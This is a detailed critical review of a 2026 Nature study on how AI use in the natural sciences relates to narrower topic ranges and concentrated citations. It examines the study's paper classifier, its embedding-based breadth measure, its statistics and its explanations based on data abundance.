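# Narrower Topics and Concentrated Citations in AI-Assisted Science: The 2026 Nature Study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans

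## The study, its data and how it identified papers that use AI

In January 2026, *Nature* published a study of how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing research in the natural sciences. Its authors are Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing and James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. They compared papers that use AI methods with papers that do not, in a collection of 41.3 million papers spanning 45 years. They disclosed in the preprint that Evans has a commercial affiliation with Google and said the company had no role in the design or analysis.

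Hao and colleagues tried to measure, with the same data, how AI affects individual scientists and how it affects science as a whole, since what is good for one may not be good for the other. AI tools clearly help some researchers. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But a tool may work much better on some questions than on others. Each scientist may then do well by choosing questions that suit the tool, while other questions get less attention.

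Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, receive nearly five times as many citations, and first lead a research team 1.37 years sooner. As a group, however, AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than an equally large sample of other papers. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Citations are also more unequally distributed among AI papers, with roughly a fifth of the papers receiving four-fifths of the citations.

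Each of these is a difference between two groups of papers, not a change in science as a whole from before AI arrived to after. The abstract's statement that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" is easy to read as describing such a change. The results therefore depend heavily on how the researchers sorted papers into the two groups.

### The collection of papers

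Hao and colleagues selected 41,298,433 English-language papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 250 million scholarly works. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six disciplines: biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. OpenAlex uses software to assign topics to each work from its title and abstract, and the authors linked those topics to broad disciplines, so a paper on the chemistry of cells can count in both chemistry and biology. Biology and medicine dominate the data. In the larger collection used for the preprint (the draft posted in December 2024), they made up about seven in ten discipline assignments, and geology under 4%. The authors also report their main comparisons separately for each discipline, so the overall results do not hide those for the smaller ones.

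Hao, Xu, Li and Evans deliberately left out computer science, mathematics and engineering because researchers in those fields invent most AI methods, and the study concerns what happens when other scientists adopt them. The collection therefore excludes a paper that introduces a new learning algorithm but includes a geologist's paper that applies the algorithm to seismic records. It also excludes the humanities and social sciences.

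The authors divided the 45 years into three eras. The machine-learning era runs from 1980 to 2014 and begins in the decade when researchers worked out back-propagation, the standard way of training a neural network by passing its errors backwards through its layers. The deep-learning era, from 2015 to 2022, begins with ResNet, a design that made very deep networks trainable. The generative-AI era starts in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and contains 4,797,614 of the papers, or about 12%. The eras are defined only by date, so a 2024 paper that uses a technique from the 1990s belongs to the generative-AI era.

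OpenAlex has loose criteria for including papers. As a check, Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science, a more selective index, and got consistent results.

### How the classifier works

Hao, Xu, Li and Evans trained a classifier to identify papers that use AI, because 41 million abstracts were too many to read. They started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, and with further training on labelled examples it can sort texts into categories. They trained one copy on titles and another on abstracts. Each copy estimates the probability that a paper uses AI, and the average of the two determines how the paper is classified. According to the preprint, the title model takes in at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the abstract model at most 256, or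 roughly 200 English words. A method named only in the last line of a long abstract can therefore be cut off.

The researchers had no large set of papers already labelled as using AI or not, so they used the place of publication as a stand-in for labels when training the model. The positive examples were papers from eight AI journals and conferences, including *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the International Conference on Machine Learning, that OpenAlex also assigned to one of the six natural sciences. The negative examples were a random 1% of the remaining natural-science papers. The preprint gives 26,165 positive and 291,035 negative examples. The researchers repeated positive examples until the two groups were equal in size, and held back a tenth of the data to choose the best version of the model.

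Eight venues are only a small sample of where AI work appears, so Hao and colleagues added a second round of training. They ran the model over all of OpenAlex and averaged its probabilities for each journal and conference. They then added to the list of AI venues any with more than 100 papers and an average above 80%, and any with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in its name. From this longer list, they used 31,311 natural-science papers as the new positive examples for further training. The final classifier combines the best models from both rounds. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the collection.

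The labels in this procedure are rough. The model learned to recognise text that resembles the natural-science papers in AI venues, which is close to, but not the same as, recognising papers that use AI. The random negatives must also include some mislabelled AI papers, but only a few, because AI papers are rare. Only human readers could determine whether resemblance to papers in AI venues worked as a stand-in for using AI.

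### The check against human readers

Twelve annotators with experience of AI research judged 1,320 papers without seeing the classifier's results. Three of them read each paper, and the study treated the majority view as the correct answer. The sample had 220 papers from each discipline. Of these 1,320 papers, 737 came from the machine-learning years, 393 from the deep-learning years and 190 from 2023 onward.

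Hao and colleagues measured agreement among the annotators with Fleiss's kappa, which is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the largest amount possible. Zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.964. If half the papers in the sample used AI, any two annotators would have agreed on about 98% of the sample. However, all twelve had a background in electrical engineering and computer science, and only two combined it with physics or biology. People with the same training will tend to agree on what counts as using AI, and a panel of statisticians or chemists might have judged differently.

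The classifier's own score was an F1 of 0.875. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall, the share of papers using AI that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a sample contains 100 AI papers, and a classifier flags 90 papers, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.89, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 score is 0.84. In the study, F1 ranged from 0.826 on one batch of geology papers to 0.935 on one batch of medical papers. It was lower for the machine-learning era (0.852) than for the two later eras (0.896 and 0.892).

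A score of 0.875 is respectable, but its implications for the full collection depend on how many AI papers the sample contained. At a rate of 0.75%, a random draw of 1,320 papers would include about ten. The supplementary tables break the sample down by discipline and era without giving the number of AI papers, but the scores show that it was far above ten. One batch included 33 biology papers from the deep-learning era, on which the classifier scored 0.920. With 33 papers, that score is possible only if the classifier correctly flagged 23 AI papers and made four mistakes. At least 23 of the 33 papers, or about 70%, therefore used AI, so the researchers must have oversampled AI papers.

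That was sensible, since they could have learned very little from ten AI papers. But the score does not transfer to the full collection, where almost no papers use AI and even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. If the classifier wrongly flags one non-AI paper in a thousand, it produces about 41,000 false alarms across the collection, or 13% of all the papers it flagged. At two in a thousand, the share passes a quarter. If half of the test sample, 660 papers, did not use AI, the annotators would expect to find about one false alarm at either rate, so they could not tell a good classifier from a mediocre one.

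The authors may instead have drawn half the sample from papers the classifier had flagged. In that case, the precision they measured does apply to the full collection, but recall is uncertain. One overlooked AI paper among 660 unflagged ones would represent about 62,000 overlooked papers in the collection.

AI-assisted papers that the classifier missed affect the study's comparisons less than papers it wrongly labeled as using AI. The non-AI group has 41 million papers, so a few hundred thousand misclassified ones hardly change it. The AI group is smaller, so errors there have a larger effect. If the wrongly labeled papers resemble ordinary papers, they will mostly make a real difference between the groups look smaller. They could exaggerate the difference only if they were unusually similar to one another.

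### What counts as AI

The study's supplement lists the methods that AI papers used most often in each period, including many that few people would now call AI. From 2006 to 2015 the most common was the support vector machine, which sorts data into classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. Principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to the few combinations that account for most of the variation, ranked third in the same years. In chemistry it ranked first from 1991 to 2005 and was still second in 2025. Convolutional neural networks, best known for recognising images, have led the overall list since 2016. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, ranked sixth in 2023, fourth in 2024 and third in 2025.

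One could object that this definition of AI is too broad to be useful. Principal component analysis and logistic regression are standard statistical methods that are decades old. If they count as AI, it is hard to say why linear regression or the t-test should not, and the study is then about quantitative data analysis and its long-run trends, which recent tools may have done little to change. The supplement's lists for chemistry and geology do include linear regression, which supports this objection.

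The classifier is stricter in practice than it looks from those lists. Regression is so common in medicine that flagging every use of it would have returned far more than 0.75% of papers. A paper is flagged only if its title or abstract features its method, in language like that of an AI venue. Hao and colleagues also repeated the collective comparisons using only papers from 2023 onward, and the results pointed the same way. The objection is still a good reason not to treat the headline figures as a verdict on today's AI. Support vector machines still ranked second in 2025, and in the typical AI paper in this study, a scientist trained a model to find patterns in a dataset.

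The definition is also too narrow in one respect. The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so it misses any AI use that authors don't mention there, and this matters more each year. A biologist who has a chatbot write analysis code and polish the draft, or who looks up a predicted protein structure, will seldom say so in the abstract. Such use is now ordinary. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week. Codreanu and colleagues, many of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, also examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. They found that scientists use language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, which is the kind of work that abstracts leave out. OpenAI counted almost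 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, nearly 50% more than a year earlier, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026).

The 0.75% figure is a share of papers going back to 1980, when hardly anyone used AI, while the figure of nearly half is a share of people in 2026. The share of AI papers has risen in all six disciplines, and faster in each era than in the one before. The gap between the two figures is therefore less dramatic than it looks, but no plausible adjustment closes it. In the most recent years, "non-AI paper" can only mean a paper that does not present AI as part of its method, and many of these papers will have been produced with a chatbot's help. The study cannot show whether such help narrows science or broadens it. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues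 describe a tilt toward safer questions, which hints at narrowing, but this is their account of their own work, not a measurement of their papers.

### Placing papers in a space

To compare the range of topics in the two groups of papers, Hao and colleagues needed a measure of how far apart two papers are, so they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a paper a position in a space, much as latitude and longitude give a town a position on a map. Papers with similar text get positions close together. They took the embeddings from SPECTER 2.0, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built for scientific papers, which assigns each paper 768 numbers.

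If each paper were described by only two numbers, one might rise with how much the paper concerns medical images and the other with how much it concerns proteins. A paper on finding tumours in mammograms might sit at (8, 1), a paper on finding tumours in lung scans at (7, 2), and a paper on how an enzyme folds at (1, 9). The straight-line distance between the two tumour papers is 1.4 units, while the distance between the mammogram paper and the enzyme paper is 10.6 units. The individual numbers in the real space don't have such clear meanings, but distance works in the same way. The study measures topic range as the distance from the centre of a sample of papers to the paper farthest from that centre.

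The text classifier picks out papers that share a technical vocabulary, and the embedding places papers with similar text near each other. If the mammogram paper and the enzyme paper both mention a convolutional neural network in their abstracts, the embedding will probably place them a little closer together than their subjects alone would justify. Some of the narrowness could therefore come from how the AI papers were selected, and any set of papers selected by shared terms might show a little of it. Comparing AI papers with papers on another spreading technique would help separate this effect from a real difference in topic range. Hao and colleagues made such a comparison with nanotechnology, using papers with "nano" in the title, but only for citation counts, not topic range.

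### The preprint and the published version

Hao, Xu, Li and Evans changed the study considerably between the December 2024 preprint and the version in *Nature*. The collection of papers shrank by 39%, even though it covered an additional year, to 2025, but the collective results hardly changed.

| | Preprint, December 2024 | *Nature*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the collection | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
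| Topic range of AI papers, against other papers | 4.96% smaller | 4.63% smaller |
| Citations among papers that cite the same work | 24.4% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Gini coefficient of citations to AI papers (0 = all equal, 1 = one paper has them all) | 0.753 | 0.754 |
| Papers published by scientists who use AI, against others | 1.67 times as many | 3.02 times as many |
| Head start in leading a research team | about 4 years | 1.37 years |

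This consistency is good evidence that the collective results do not depend on exactly which papers were in the collection. It does not show whether the classifier or the embeddings are biased, because both versions use the same approach to each, so any such bias would be present in both.

The career figures, however, changed considerably between the preprint and the published version. The advantage in output went from 67% to threefold, and the head start in leading a team fell by about two-thirds. Part of the change comes from the method. For the preprint, Hao and colleagues estimated the head start by fitting an exponential curve to the years that junior scientists took to lead a team. For the published version, they compared survival curves, which track the share of junior scientists who have yet to lead one, and counted someone as having left science after three years without a publication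 instead of two. The direction is the same in both versions, but the size of the career advantage is much less certain than reporting it to two decimal places implies.

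## How the range of topics was measured and how far it shrank

Hao, Xu and colleagues call their measure of topic range "knowledge extent" in their *Nature* paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They calculate it the same way in the preprint.

### The calculation

The starting point is each paper's SPECTER 2.0 embedding, which is based on up to 288 tokens of its title and abstract. For each discipline, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 non-AI papers at random. They averaged the positions within each group, one number at a time, to find its centre. Then they measured the distance from the centre to every paper in the group and kept only the largest:

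c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

KE = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖ for i from 1 to n

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, n is 1,000, c is the centre and KE is the knowledge extent. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two positions' 768 coordinates. In each discipline, the researchers repeated the draw 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for non-AI papers, then compared the median knowledge extents.

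The samples have to be the same size because a larger collection is more likely to contain unusual papers. Non-AI papers outnumber AI papers by about 130 to one, so they would look broader just because there are more of them. Hao and colleagues took this precaution from Staša Milojević, an information scientist at Indiana University. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) used the titles of 20 million articles to track the breadth of physics, astronomy and biomedicine over many decades. Milojević split the titles into phrases of up to three words, took batches of 10,000 phrases (about 3,000 articles), and counted the different phrases in each batch to measure how many concepts it covered.

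Hao and colleagues kept the equal batches but replaced the count of phrases with the largest distance between any paper in a batch and the batch's centre. The two measures differ more than their similar names suggest. The count rises a little with every paper on a new subject, however near or far that subject is from the rest. The largest distance depends on a single paper, and the other 999 affect it only by determining where the centre lies.

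### How much one paper can matter

Suppose a sample has four papers and each position has only two numbers. The papers sit at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the corners of a square. Their centre is (1, 1), and every paper is 1.41 units from it. Now suppose the sample also has a fifth paper at (9, 1).

| | Four papers | With a fifth at (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (1, 1) | (2.6, 1) |
| Largest distance from the centre (knowledge extent) | 1.41 | 6.40 |
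| Average distance from the centre | 1.41 | 2.86 |
| Number of different positions | 4 | 5 |

One paper multiplies the knowledge extent by 4.5 but only doubles the average distance and raises a Milojević-style count by 25%.

In the real study, taking the median of 1,000 draws gives some protection against outliers, because a single extreme paper among millions would appear in too few samples to change the median. But the median still depends on the papers farthest from the centre of each group. If one paper in 1,440 lies beyond a certain distance from the centre, a sample of 1,000 has an even chance of including at least one such paper. The median knowledge extent is therefore roughly the distance that only the most remote 0.07% of papers exceed. How the other 99.93% are spread within that distance has little effect on it.

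Some of those remote papers will be unusual research, and others will be misfiled. Milojević traced a 1963 jump in the measured breadth of astronomy to 46 medical articles from *The Lancet* that Web of Science had listed under the *Astrophysical Journal*. Those articles together produced a visible spike in a count of phrases, but a single misfiled article could set the knowledge extent of a whole sample.

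Stray documents probably affect the two groups unequally. A paper enters the AI group only if its title and abstract read like AI research. The non-AI group contains everything else, including stray documents such as editorials, letters, corrections and papers that OpenAlex's software assigned to the wrong discipline. In the supplement to the study's 2024 preprint, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues report that reviews, editorials and other special pieces made up 9.26% of the 27.4 million papers with complete reference records. They removed these pieces and compared citations again, but they report no such test for topic range. Some of the difference in knowledge extent may therefore come from stray documents rather than from what scientists study.

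### The results

The 4.63% difference is between the median knowledge extents for all six disciplines combined. AI papers also had a smaller extent in each discipline.

Hao and colleagues then divided the disciplines into more than 200 subfields and found that AI papers had a smaller extent in over 70% of them. So even if AI papers gather in certain areas, such as medical imaging within medicine, that does not fully explain their narrower coverage of whole disciplines. If AI papers and other papers were equally broad, AI papers would have a smaller extent in about half the subfields by chance, and 70% of 200 is well above that. However, AI papers were not narrower in as many as 60 or 70 subfields.

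The subfield result is less certain than the one for disciplines. The 310,957 AI papers average about 1,200 per subfield across some 250 subfields. Papers that belong to several subfields raise that average, but the smaller subfields probably still have fewer than 1,000 AI papers, and the researchers do not explain in the Methods how they sampled those subfields. If they let the same paper enter a sample twice, the AI samples would contain fewer different papers than the non-AI samples, which alone would make their measured extent smaller.

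The study's second measure, knowledge entropy, concerns how evenly papers are spread. It was lower for AI papers in all six disciplines, so they are more clustered. This is useful support, because entropy normally depends on the whole sample and one remote paper hardly affects it. The usual formula is

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₖ ln qₖ)

where q₁ is the share of papers in the first topic, q₂ the share in the second, and so on for k topics. If 1,000 papers are divided equally among ten topics, H is 2.30. If 910 of them are in one topic and each of the other nine has ten papers, H is 0.50, although both samples cover ten topics.

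The published Methods include the full formula for knowledge extent but no formula for entropy. They also omit how the researchers divided a continuous space into topics and which logarithm they used. The entropy values plotted in the paper are around 6, which corresponds to about 400 equally common topics with natural logarithms but 64 with base-2 logarithms. The direction of the entropy result is therefore informative, but its size is hard to interpret.

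### What 4.63% means

The abstract describes the 4.63% as a loss of "volume", but the formula measures a radius, and volume shrinks much faster than radius. A circle with a radius 4.63% shorter has 9% less area, and a sphere has 13% less volume. In 768 dimensions, the smaller ball would have less than a quadrillionth of the larger one's volume, but that number is meaningless as a description of science because papers do not fill a ball evenly. Elsewhere in the paper, Hao and colleagues call the measure a "diameter", in quotation marks, which is more accurate because a radius and a diameter shrink by the same percentage.

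The figure compares distances, so it cannot be converted into a number of topics. *The Thrill of Surprise*, the University of Chicago's summary of the study, describes the result as "nearly 5% less topical ground", which could be read as a share of topics lost. The plotted extents lie between about 11 and 14 units, so the typical difference is around 0.6 of a unit. AI papers could cover every topic that other papers cover and still show this difference if their most remote papers were a little less remote. If a few papers stayed at the edge, AI papers could also cover half as many topics and show no difference.

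Hao and colleagues could have counted topics directly, since they sorted their papers into 1,883 OpenAlex topics for a different analysis. Drawing 1,000 papers from each group and counting the topics in each sample would show how many fewer topics AI papers cover, which readers would find easy to understand. It would also be closer to what Milojević did.

The smaller extent of AI papers also doesn't establish that science as a whole has narrowed, because each group's extent is measured from its own centre. AI papers could cover a smaller region that lies partly outside the one covered by other papers. Adding them to the rest of science would then widen its range.

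Milojević faced the same problem when studying large research teams. In physics and astronomy, papers by teams of ten covered 85% of the maximum extent, and in physics, papers by teams of more than 100 covered only 35%. Those papers might still have contained ideas found nowhere else. To test this, Milojević replaced some papers in a batch of single-author physics papers with papers from larger teams. If the larger teams had been covering different concepts, the number of different phrases should have risen at first. It fell immediately, so the larger teams were mostly repeating concepts that the single authors already covered. Hao and colleagues report no equivalent test for AI papers. Without one, their result supports the claim that AI papers are less spread out than other papers, but not that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics because of them.

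Milojević's results make it unlikely that team size explains the narrower range. Larger teams might produce a narrower range, but AI teams are on average 1.33 people smaller than other teams, so any effect of team size should make AI papers look slightly broader.

### Why the p-values are so small

Hao and colleagues report that the difference in knowledge extent is significant at p < 0.001 in every discipline. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were the same. Here, the very small p-value mostly reflects how many times the researchers repeated the draw, rather than how large or well established the effect is.

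Hao, Xu, Li and Evans used a median test. For each discipline, it pools the 1,000 values for AI papers with the 1,000 for non-AI papers, finds the median of all 2,000, and counts how many from each group lie above it. If the groups did not differ, about 500 from each would be above the median. The weakest result among the six disciplines has a test statistic of 84.05. With the standard continuity correction, this implies that 603 non-AI samples and 397 AI samples were above the pooled median. The probability of such an uneven split by chance is about one in twenty quintillion. The difference is still modest, since about four in ten AI samples in that discipline were broader than the pooled median.

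With 10,000 draws instead of 1,000 and the same 60–40 split, the statistic would be about 850 and the p-value far smaller still. The extra draws would come from the same papers, so they would add no new evidence about science. They would only make it more certain that repeating the calculation on this collection would put the groups in the same order.

The p-value therefore leaves out the larger sources of uncertainty, which are whether the classifier chose the right papers, whether OpenAlex put them in the right disciplines and whether distances between embeddings match differences between topics. It also does not show whether AI caused the difference. The p-value would be equally small whether AI narrowed what scientists study or scientists took up AI in areas that were already narrow.

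### The shared-vocabulary objection

Conor Griffin, who works at Google DeepMind, raised a more basic problem in a comment on Programmable Mutter, a newsletter by the political scientist Henry Farrell. He argued that papers selected for their shared technical terms will lie closer together in the embedding space "by definition", whatever their subjects. Griffin has a stake in the answer, since Google DeepMind makes AI tools for scientists.

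The classifier and SPECTER 2.0 both use a paper's title and abstract, so the words that put a paper in the AI group also help determine its position. Those words are often prominent. The most frequent OpenAlex topics that Hao and colleagues list for their AI papers include "Artificial Intelligence" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" alongside the usual subjects of each discipline. The makers of SPECTER 2.0 also used citations to train it to place related papers near each other. A geologist and a cardiologist who both use convolutional networks may cite the same computer science papers, which could also bring their work closer together in the model.

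Milojević faced a similar problem, since titles in different fields have different structures, and so compared batches only within a field and advised readers not to rank physics against biomedicine. Hao and colleagues also compare papers within a discipline, such as chemistry, but they chose one group for its vocabulary and the other for lacking that vocabulary.

Shared vocabulary reduces the spread of AI papers in two ways. An abstract has limited room, so sentences about a neural network leave less for the subject. AI papers also resemble one another in method, while the non-AI group includes clinical trials, X-ray crystallography, fieldwork and every other method. Adding the same words to every abstract would not necessarily bring the papers closer together. If it moved every paper by the same amount in the same direction, the centre would move too and the distances would not change.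 AI papers are not narrower by definition, because they could have been broader overall if their subjects had varied enough to make up for the shared vocabulary. In up to three in ten subfields, they were not narrower.

Differences in method could produce the whole 4.63% reduction, with no difference in subject, if they accounted for only about 9% of the squared distance from the centre among non-AI papers and none of it among AI papers. Suppose that a paper's distance from the centre has one part due to its subject and another due to its method, at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras, the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole. If the most remote non-AI paper is 13 units from the centre, the squared distance is 169. Without the part due to method, about 9%, the squared distance is 153.7 and the distance is 12.4 units, which is 4.63% shorter.

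AI papers differ in method, since some use support vector machines and others use language models. Method would therefore have to account for somewhat more than 9% of the distance between papers to explain the narrowing. Nobody has measured its actual share, but abstracts usually describe the method at some length, so 9% is a plausible guess. A 40% difference in knowledge extent would have been much harder to explain this way.

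### What the authors' checks answer

Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways, and AI papers remained narrower each time. The supplement to the first preprint includes a comparison limited to papers that Web of Science also lists. The checks on dimensions and on the type of distance came later, in the supplement to the accepted version. *Nature* received the paper in January 2025 and accepted it that November. The journal names Giovanni Colavizza, Luis Nunes Amaral and Catherine Shea among the reviewers and makes the reviewers' reports available.

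The Web of Science check used 23,576,370 papers and covered both knowledge extent and entropy. Web of Science is more selective than OpenAlex, so the check largely addresses the concern that obscure or low-quality journals produce the difference. It only partly addresses the concern about stray documents, because selective journals also publish letters and editorials, and Web of Science also misfiles some papers, such as the *Lancet* articles filed under astronomy. It does not address the concern about shared vocabulary, because the papers in the smaller collection have the same abstracts, classifier labels and embeddings as before.

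Hao and colleagues also ran a second check, on whether the result depended on the number of dimensions. When positions have hundreds of coordinates, many small, unimportant differences can add up to a large part of the distance between two papers. They used principal component analysis to reduce the 768 coordinates to 135 that retain 90% of the variation between papers, and again found a smaller extent and lower entropy for AI papers. They also compared the distances between 3,000 pairs of papers in 86, 135 and 197 dimensions with the original distances, and reported correlations that were all above 0.95.

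This is a good answer to the worry that the result is noise from minor coordinates. It does not separate method from subject, because the reduction keeps whatever varies most between papers. If the difference between a neural network and a clinical trial is one of the main ways papers vary, the reduction will keep it. The correlations are also less reassuring than they look, because they describe randomly chosen pairs, while knowledge extent depends on the most remote paper in a sample. Even a correlation of 0.95 allows differences of a few per cent.

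In the third check, Hao and colleagues replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two positions as seen from the origin. Papers at (2, 2) and (4, 4) lie in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero, although they are 2.83 units apart in a straight line. AI papers again had a smaller extent, so the result does not depend on some papers having larger numbers in their embeddings. Hao and colleagues did not repeat the entropy comparison with cosine distance. They note that the two kinds of distance are highly correlated in their data, so this was not a demanding check. If shared vocabulary pulls AI papers in the same direction, it will reduce the angles between them as well as the distances.

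Hao and colleagues also compared papers within groups of topics that had similar amounts of data, funding or earlier impact, and AI papers were narrower in every group. This partly answers another of Griffin's objections, that scientists use AI mainly where it already suits the subject. It does not remove the effect of vocabulary, because AI papers within each group still share technical terms.

All these checks used the same classifier and the same SPECTER 2.0 embeddings, and all measured knowledge extent by the most remote paper. Shared vocabulary would probably make AI papers look narrower in most disciplines and subfields, in either index and with either kind of distance, so the consistency of the results cannot rule out that explanation. A direct test would remove the names of methods from every abstract, including terms such as "clinical trial" and "spectroscopy" from the non-AI papers,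 and recompute the embeddings. If AI papers were still about 4.6% narrower, the difference would be much more likely to come from what they study.

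## Why AI papers gather in data-rich topics, and whether AI is the cause

Hao and colleagues think AI papers gather in certain topics mainly because those topics have more data. This assumes that the papers cover a narrower range of subjects, and not just of vocabulary. Most of the methods in the study learn from large numbers of examples, so they suit a topic with a million labelled scans much better than one with a few dozen fossils. The researchers worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, will get less attention.

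Hao and colleagues tested four features that might explain why AI is used more in some topics than in others. For three of the features, they compared the feature with AI's share of the papers in each of 1,883 OpenAlex topics. These comparisons don't use distances between embeddings, so most of the objections to knowledge extent don't apply.

| Possible attraction | What the researchers measured | Result |
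|---|---|---|
| Topicality (some topics inherently suit AI) | Which papers cite AI papers | Non-AI papers cite them more often than AI papers do |
| Earlier impact | Average citations and disruption scores of the topic's non-AI papers | Correlations below 0.1 |
| Funding priority | How far the chance that an AI paper has funding departs from the average | Correlations below 0.1 |
| Data abundance | How often the topic's papers use words such as "data" and "dataset" | Correlations of 0.24, 0.36 and 0.43 in the three eras |

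### What the four tests show

The topicality test is the weakest. Hao and colleagues reasoned that if AI papers had their own separate set of topics, they would mostly cite one another. But AI papers are only 0.75% of the collection. If their reference lists are of ordinary length, they would have to cite AI papers 132 times as readily as non-AI papers do to supply half of the citations to AI papers. Even if AI papers were 2% of the collection, they would have to do so 49 times as readily. The supplement describes no adjustment for the sizes of the two groups, so it was close to inevitable that most citations to AI papers would come from non-AI papers. Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI and non-AI research show "no obvious difference in topic selection", which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that AI is more common in some topics than in others.

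Hao and colleagues measured a topic's earlier impact by citations and by the disruption score, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or along with them. Neither was related to AI's share of a topic, and they conclude that AI spreads evenly over topics of high and low influence. Yet the main text describes AI research as concentrating on "popular" topics and problems. Both statements can be true if "popular" means something other than highly cited. A topic can attract many papers that each receive an average number of citations, or AI papers can concentrate on a few problems within every topic. But the study does not compare AI's share of a topic with the number of papers on it or with how fast that number is growing, which would be the natural test of whether AI research favors topics that many researchers already work on or are moving into.

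The funding test uses 31 million acknowledgements of support from 32,437 agencies. It measures whether AI papers in a topic are unusually likely to report a grant, not how large the grants were, so an agency that paid for one enormous AI project would barely register. The result makes it less likely that funders steer AI toward particular topics, but it only weakly supports the study's broader conclusion that policy-makers' choices have no obvious effect.

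Data abundance is the only feature with a clear relationship to AI's share. Judging by the squared correlations, a straight-line relationship with data abundance accounts for about 6% of the variation in AI's share between topics in the machine-learning era, 13% in the deep-learning era and 18% in the generative-AI era. Impact and funding each account for less than 1%, so data abundance is a better predictor, but more than four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained even in the latest era. Hao and colleagues call data availability "a major impacting factor", which is fair only in comparison with the other features they tried.

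### What counting the word "data" measures

No catalogue records how much data each scientific topic has, so the study had to use a proxy. Counting words in titles and abstracts is easy and works the same way for every topic, but it measures how much scientists talk about data, which can differ from how much they have. An astronomer with a vast archive may write "spectra" and "observations" instead of "data", while the abstract of a small clinical study may add to the count with the phrase "data are limited".

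A more serious problem is that AI papers can raise the score that is supposed to explain their presence. Hao and colleagues describe counting data words in all of a topic's papers, including the AI ones, although they used only the non-AI papers for the impact test. A paper that trains a model will usually mention the dataset. Suppose that one in five ordinary papers and four in five AI papers use a data word, whatever the topic. A topic without AI papers then scores 20%, and a topic where a tenth of the papers use AI scores 26%, although scientists in both have the same amount of data.

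The size of this effect depends on how much topics differ. If the scores of ordinary papers varied between topics with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and AI's share varied independently of them with a standard deviation of 2 points, the AI papers' own vocabulary would produce a correlation of about 0.12. If AI's share varied by 5 points, the correlation would be 0.29. In both cases it would grow as AI papers became more common, and the researchers did find a growing correlation. They attribute the growth to larger models that need more data, which is plausible, but they could have checked this by leaving AI papers out of the word count.

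AI can also be the reason a topic is rich in data. Scientists often assemble collections of labelled images to train models on them.

These are reasons to doubt the exact correlations more than the general idea. Few people who have used these methods would dispute that they need data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also argue, in a different paper, *AI in Science*, that the returns to AI tools vary between domains. They contrast data-rich biology with physics, where informative anomalies are sparse. It remains uncertain whether science is worse off when researchers work where data are plentiful.

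### The streetlight effect

In an old joke, a man looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) showed that a group of sensible people can end up doing the same.

In their model, several people choose twice among projects that may have a low, medium or high value. After the first round, everyone learns the value of every project that somebody tried, and anyone can switch to the best one. Several people can choose the same project and each receive its full value, much as many scientists can build on the same discovery.

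In one of the paper's examples, five people choose among five projects over two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. If nobody knows at the start what any project is worth, the five people each try a different one. They have a 67% chance of finding a project worth 15, and each can expect to earn 14.6 over the two rounds.

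Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total, so everyone sensibly takes the known project. Each person earns 12 instead of 14.6, and nobody finds a project worth 15. The data were accurate and free but left everyone with less, because a person who explores accepts the lower expected earnings alone, while the rest of the group shares what the exploration reveals.

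Hoelzemann and colleagues then tried this on 180 participants in an online experiment run from Vienna in December 2024. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, the least valuable gem, and a 20% chance each of holding a ruby or a diamond. In some rounds the players learned what one mountain held before they began. When it held a ruby, groups explored 38.6 percentage points less of the remaining terrain than groups with no information. They also earned 5% less and were 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one. Learning the location of a topaz made no clear difference, while groups that learned the location of a diamond earned much more.

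The participants worked without AI, and the researchers gave them a fact about one option, which is much simpler than a large dataset. The experiment still shows when the concentration that Hao and colleagues describe would do harm. Data hurt the group only when they pointed to a project that was good enough to settle for but not the best available. If data-rich topics are also the most valuable ones, crowding into them is beneficial.

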